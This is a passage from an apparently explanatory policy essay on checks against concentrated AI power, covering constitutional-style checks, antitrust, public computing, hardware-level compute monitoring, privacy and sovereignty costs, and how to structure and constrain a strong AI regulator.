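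A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist some of the changes, and that many potential plotters would act only if they saw an easy opportunity. The second argument is plausible, but it rests on assumptions about how people might behave rather than on experience with advanced AI.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, approach the problem as one of constitutional design. They treat some AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, states and businesses, though they do not claim that the systems are persons. Borrowing from James Madison, an architect of the US Constitution, they combine dispersed and central checks:

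- **Dispersed checks** include local vetoes over the use of AI, competition between public, private and open-source developers, and expiry dates on any authority that people delegate to AI.
- **Central checks** include oversight bodies that can demand evidence, duties to act in the interest of people whom AI affects, and bans on AI in decisions such as criminal sentencing.

According to the proposal, too much central control creates a single point of failure, while too little lets competitors race to lower their standards. It would allow temporary centralisation when AI advances rapidly, but it does not set numerical thresholds for starting or ending it. Its local vetoes would also do little about a dangerous model that a company developed elsewhere.

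Antitrust action could reduce the power of the largest firms directly. In 1956 the American government made AT&T, then the telephone monopoly, license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that other companies, especially small and young ones, then built more on AT&T's inventions. They found no such increase in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out competitors.

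Antitrust cases are slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, won in 2024 and obtained a remedy in 2025 that did not break up the company. More competition also does not guarantee safety, because more rivals could make the AI race harder to slow down.

Public computing would give universities and governments machines that the largest companies do not control. The US began a pilot programme for researchers in 2024, partly with computing that technology companies donated. Donations make the programme cheaper but leave researchers dependent on firms they may want to criticise. A facility much smaller than a frontier company's could support independent testing, because testing takes far less computing power than training.

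### Keeping the option to restrain AI

Barnett wants governments to prepare to impose strict limits, even if they never do. They would locate existing chips, require new chips to confirm their location before working, and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment so that production stays in a few places. Developers would have to report serious incidents, their stocks of chips and their models' capabilities. Barnett also suggests protecting whistleblowers and stationing inspectors inside companies.

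Governments currently rely mostly on what companies tell them about computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty technical ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use chips. The most accurate of these tools are often the least ready for use.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Available now | Miss computers that a company owns itself |
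| Power monitoring | Available for rough detection | Cannot tell AI training from work such as climate modelling |
| Software that recognises AI training | Available if the operator cooperates | Researchers have not tested it properly against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Possible soon | Customers can split work between providers |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research | No working prototype |

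Built-in meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use, so a government that started now might wait up to eight years for them.

Recognition software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but it could still produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs are AI training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both training and other work. It would find 19 of the training runs but also flag 49 other jobs, so about 72% of its alarms would be false. Inspectors would need to look more closely at each flagged job, which takes time and may expose confidential work.

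The proposed remedies can intrude on privacy. Identity checks can require customers to name their owners and key staff and explain what they are doing. Ansari describes a less intrusive design that counts only how many chip-hours a customer uses, without looking at its data or code. Barnett discusses tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly to enforce limits on research, which would be far more intrusive.

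Ansari counts national sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through hardware. If a chip works only after a remote check, whoever controls the check could switch off another country's computers. Governments may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment need not be tamper-proof if it reliably shows that someone has tried to tamper with it. Nuclear inspectors use seals this way. Even then, countries would have to agree on who could inspect the equipment and what would happen after a violation.

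### The power of the regulator

A regulator strong enough to restrain the largest AI companies would itself hold great power. Dean Ball, who proposed licensing private standard-setters instead, has warned about giving one central regulator that much authority. An agency that can block any advanced model could protect established firms from newcomers, or let a president punish companies that criticise him. It would also attract lobbying from every industry that AI threatens.

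*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues for a new expert agency that would require safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. "Regulatory debt" refers to the problems that build up when governments regulate new technology with laws written for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that the president already regulates AI through export controls and informal pressure, which are less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. If they are right, the choice is partly about whether the government uses its power over AI under published rules.

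Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a compromise in the form of a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American securities brokers. Altman and Musk praised the proposal, while Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a bad idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart also criticise the proposal, noting that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress under the supervision of a government agency. The advocacy group Better Markets sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. A private AI regulator without a government supervisor would probably be weaker still.

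Ball's concern is a better reason to divide a regulator's powers than to have no regulator. One way to divide them is to separate promotion from regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, after critics argued that it had put promotion before safety. All three AI bills risk repeating this problem because they would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business.

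Congress could also separate the people who test a model from the official who decides whether to block it, and require that official to publish criteria and give reasons. Courts are another check, but their effect depends on timing. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government would need a court's agreement before blocking a model, so the company could go ahead in a doubtful case. If the government could instead block the model for a few weeks while a court reviewed the decision, a doubtful case would lead to a delay. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days in June without such a review. A short legal deadline would limit the damage from a mistaken or vindictive order while giving officials time to stop a dangerous release.
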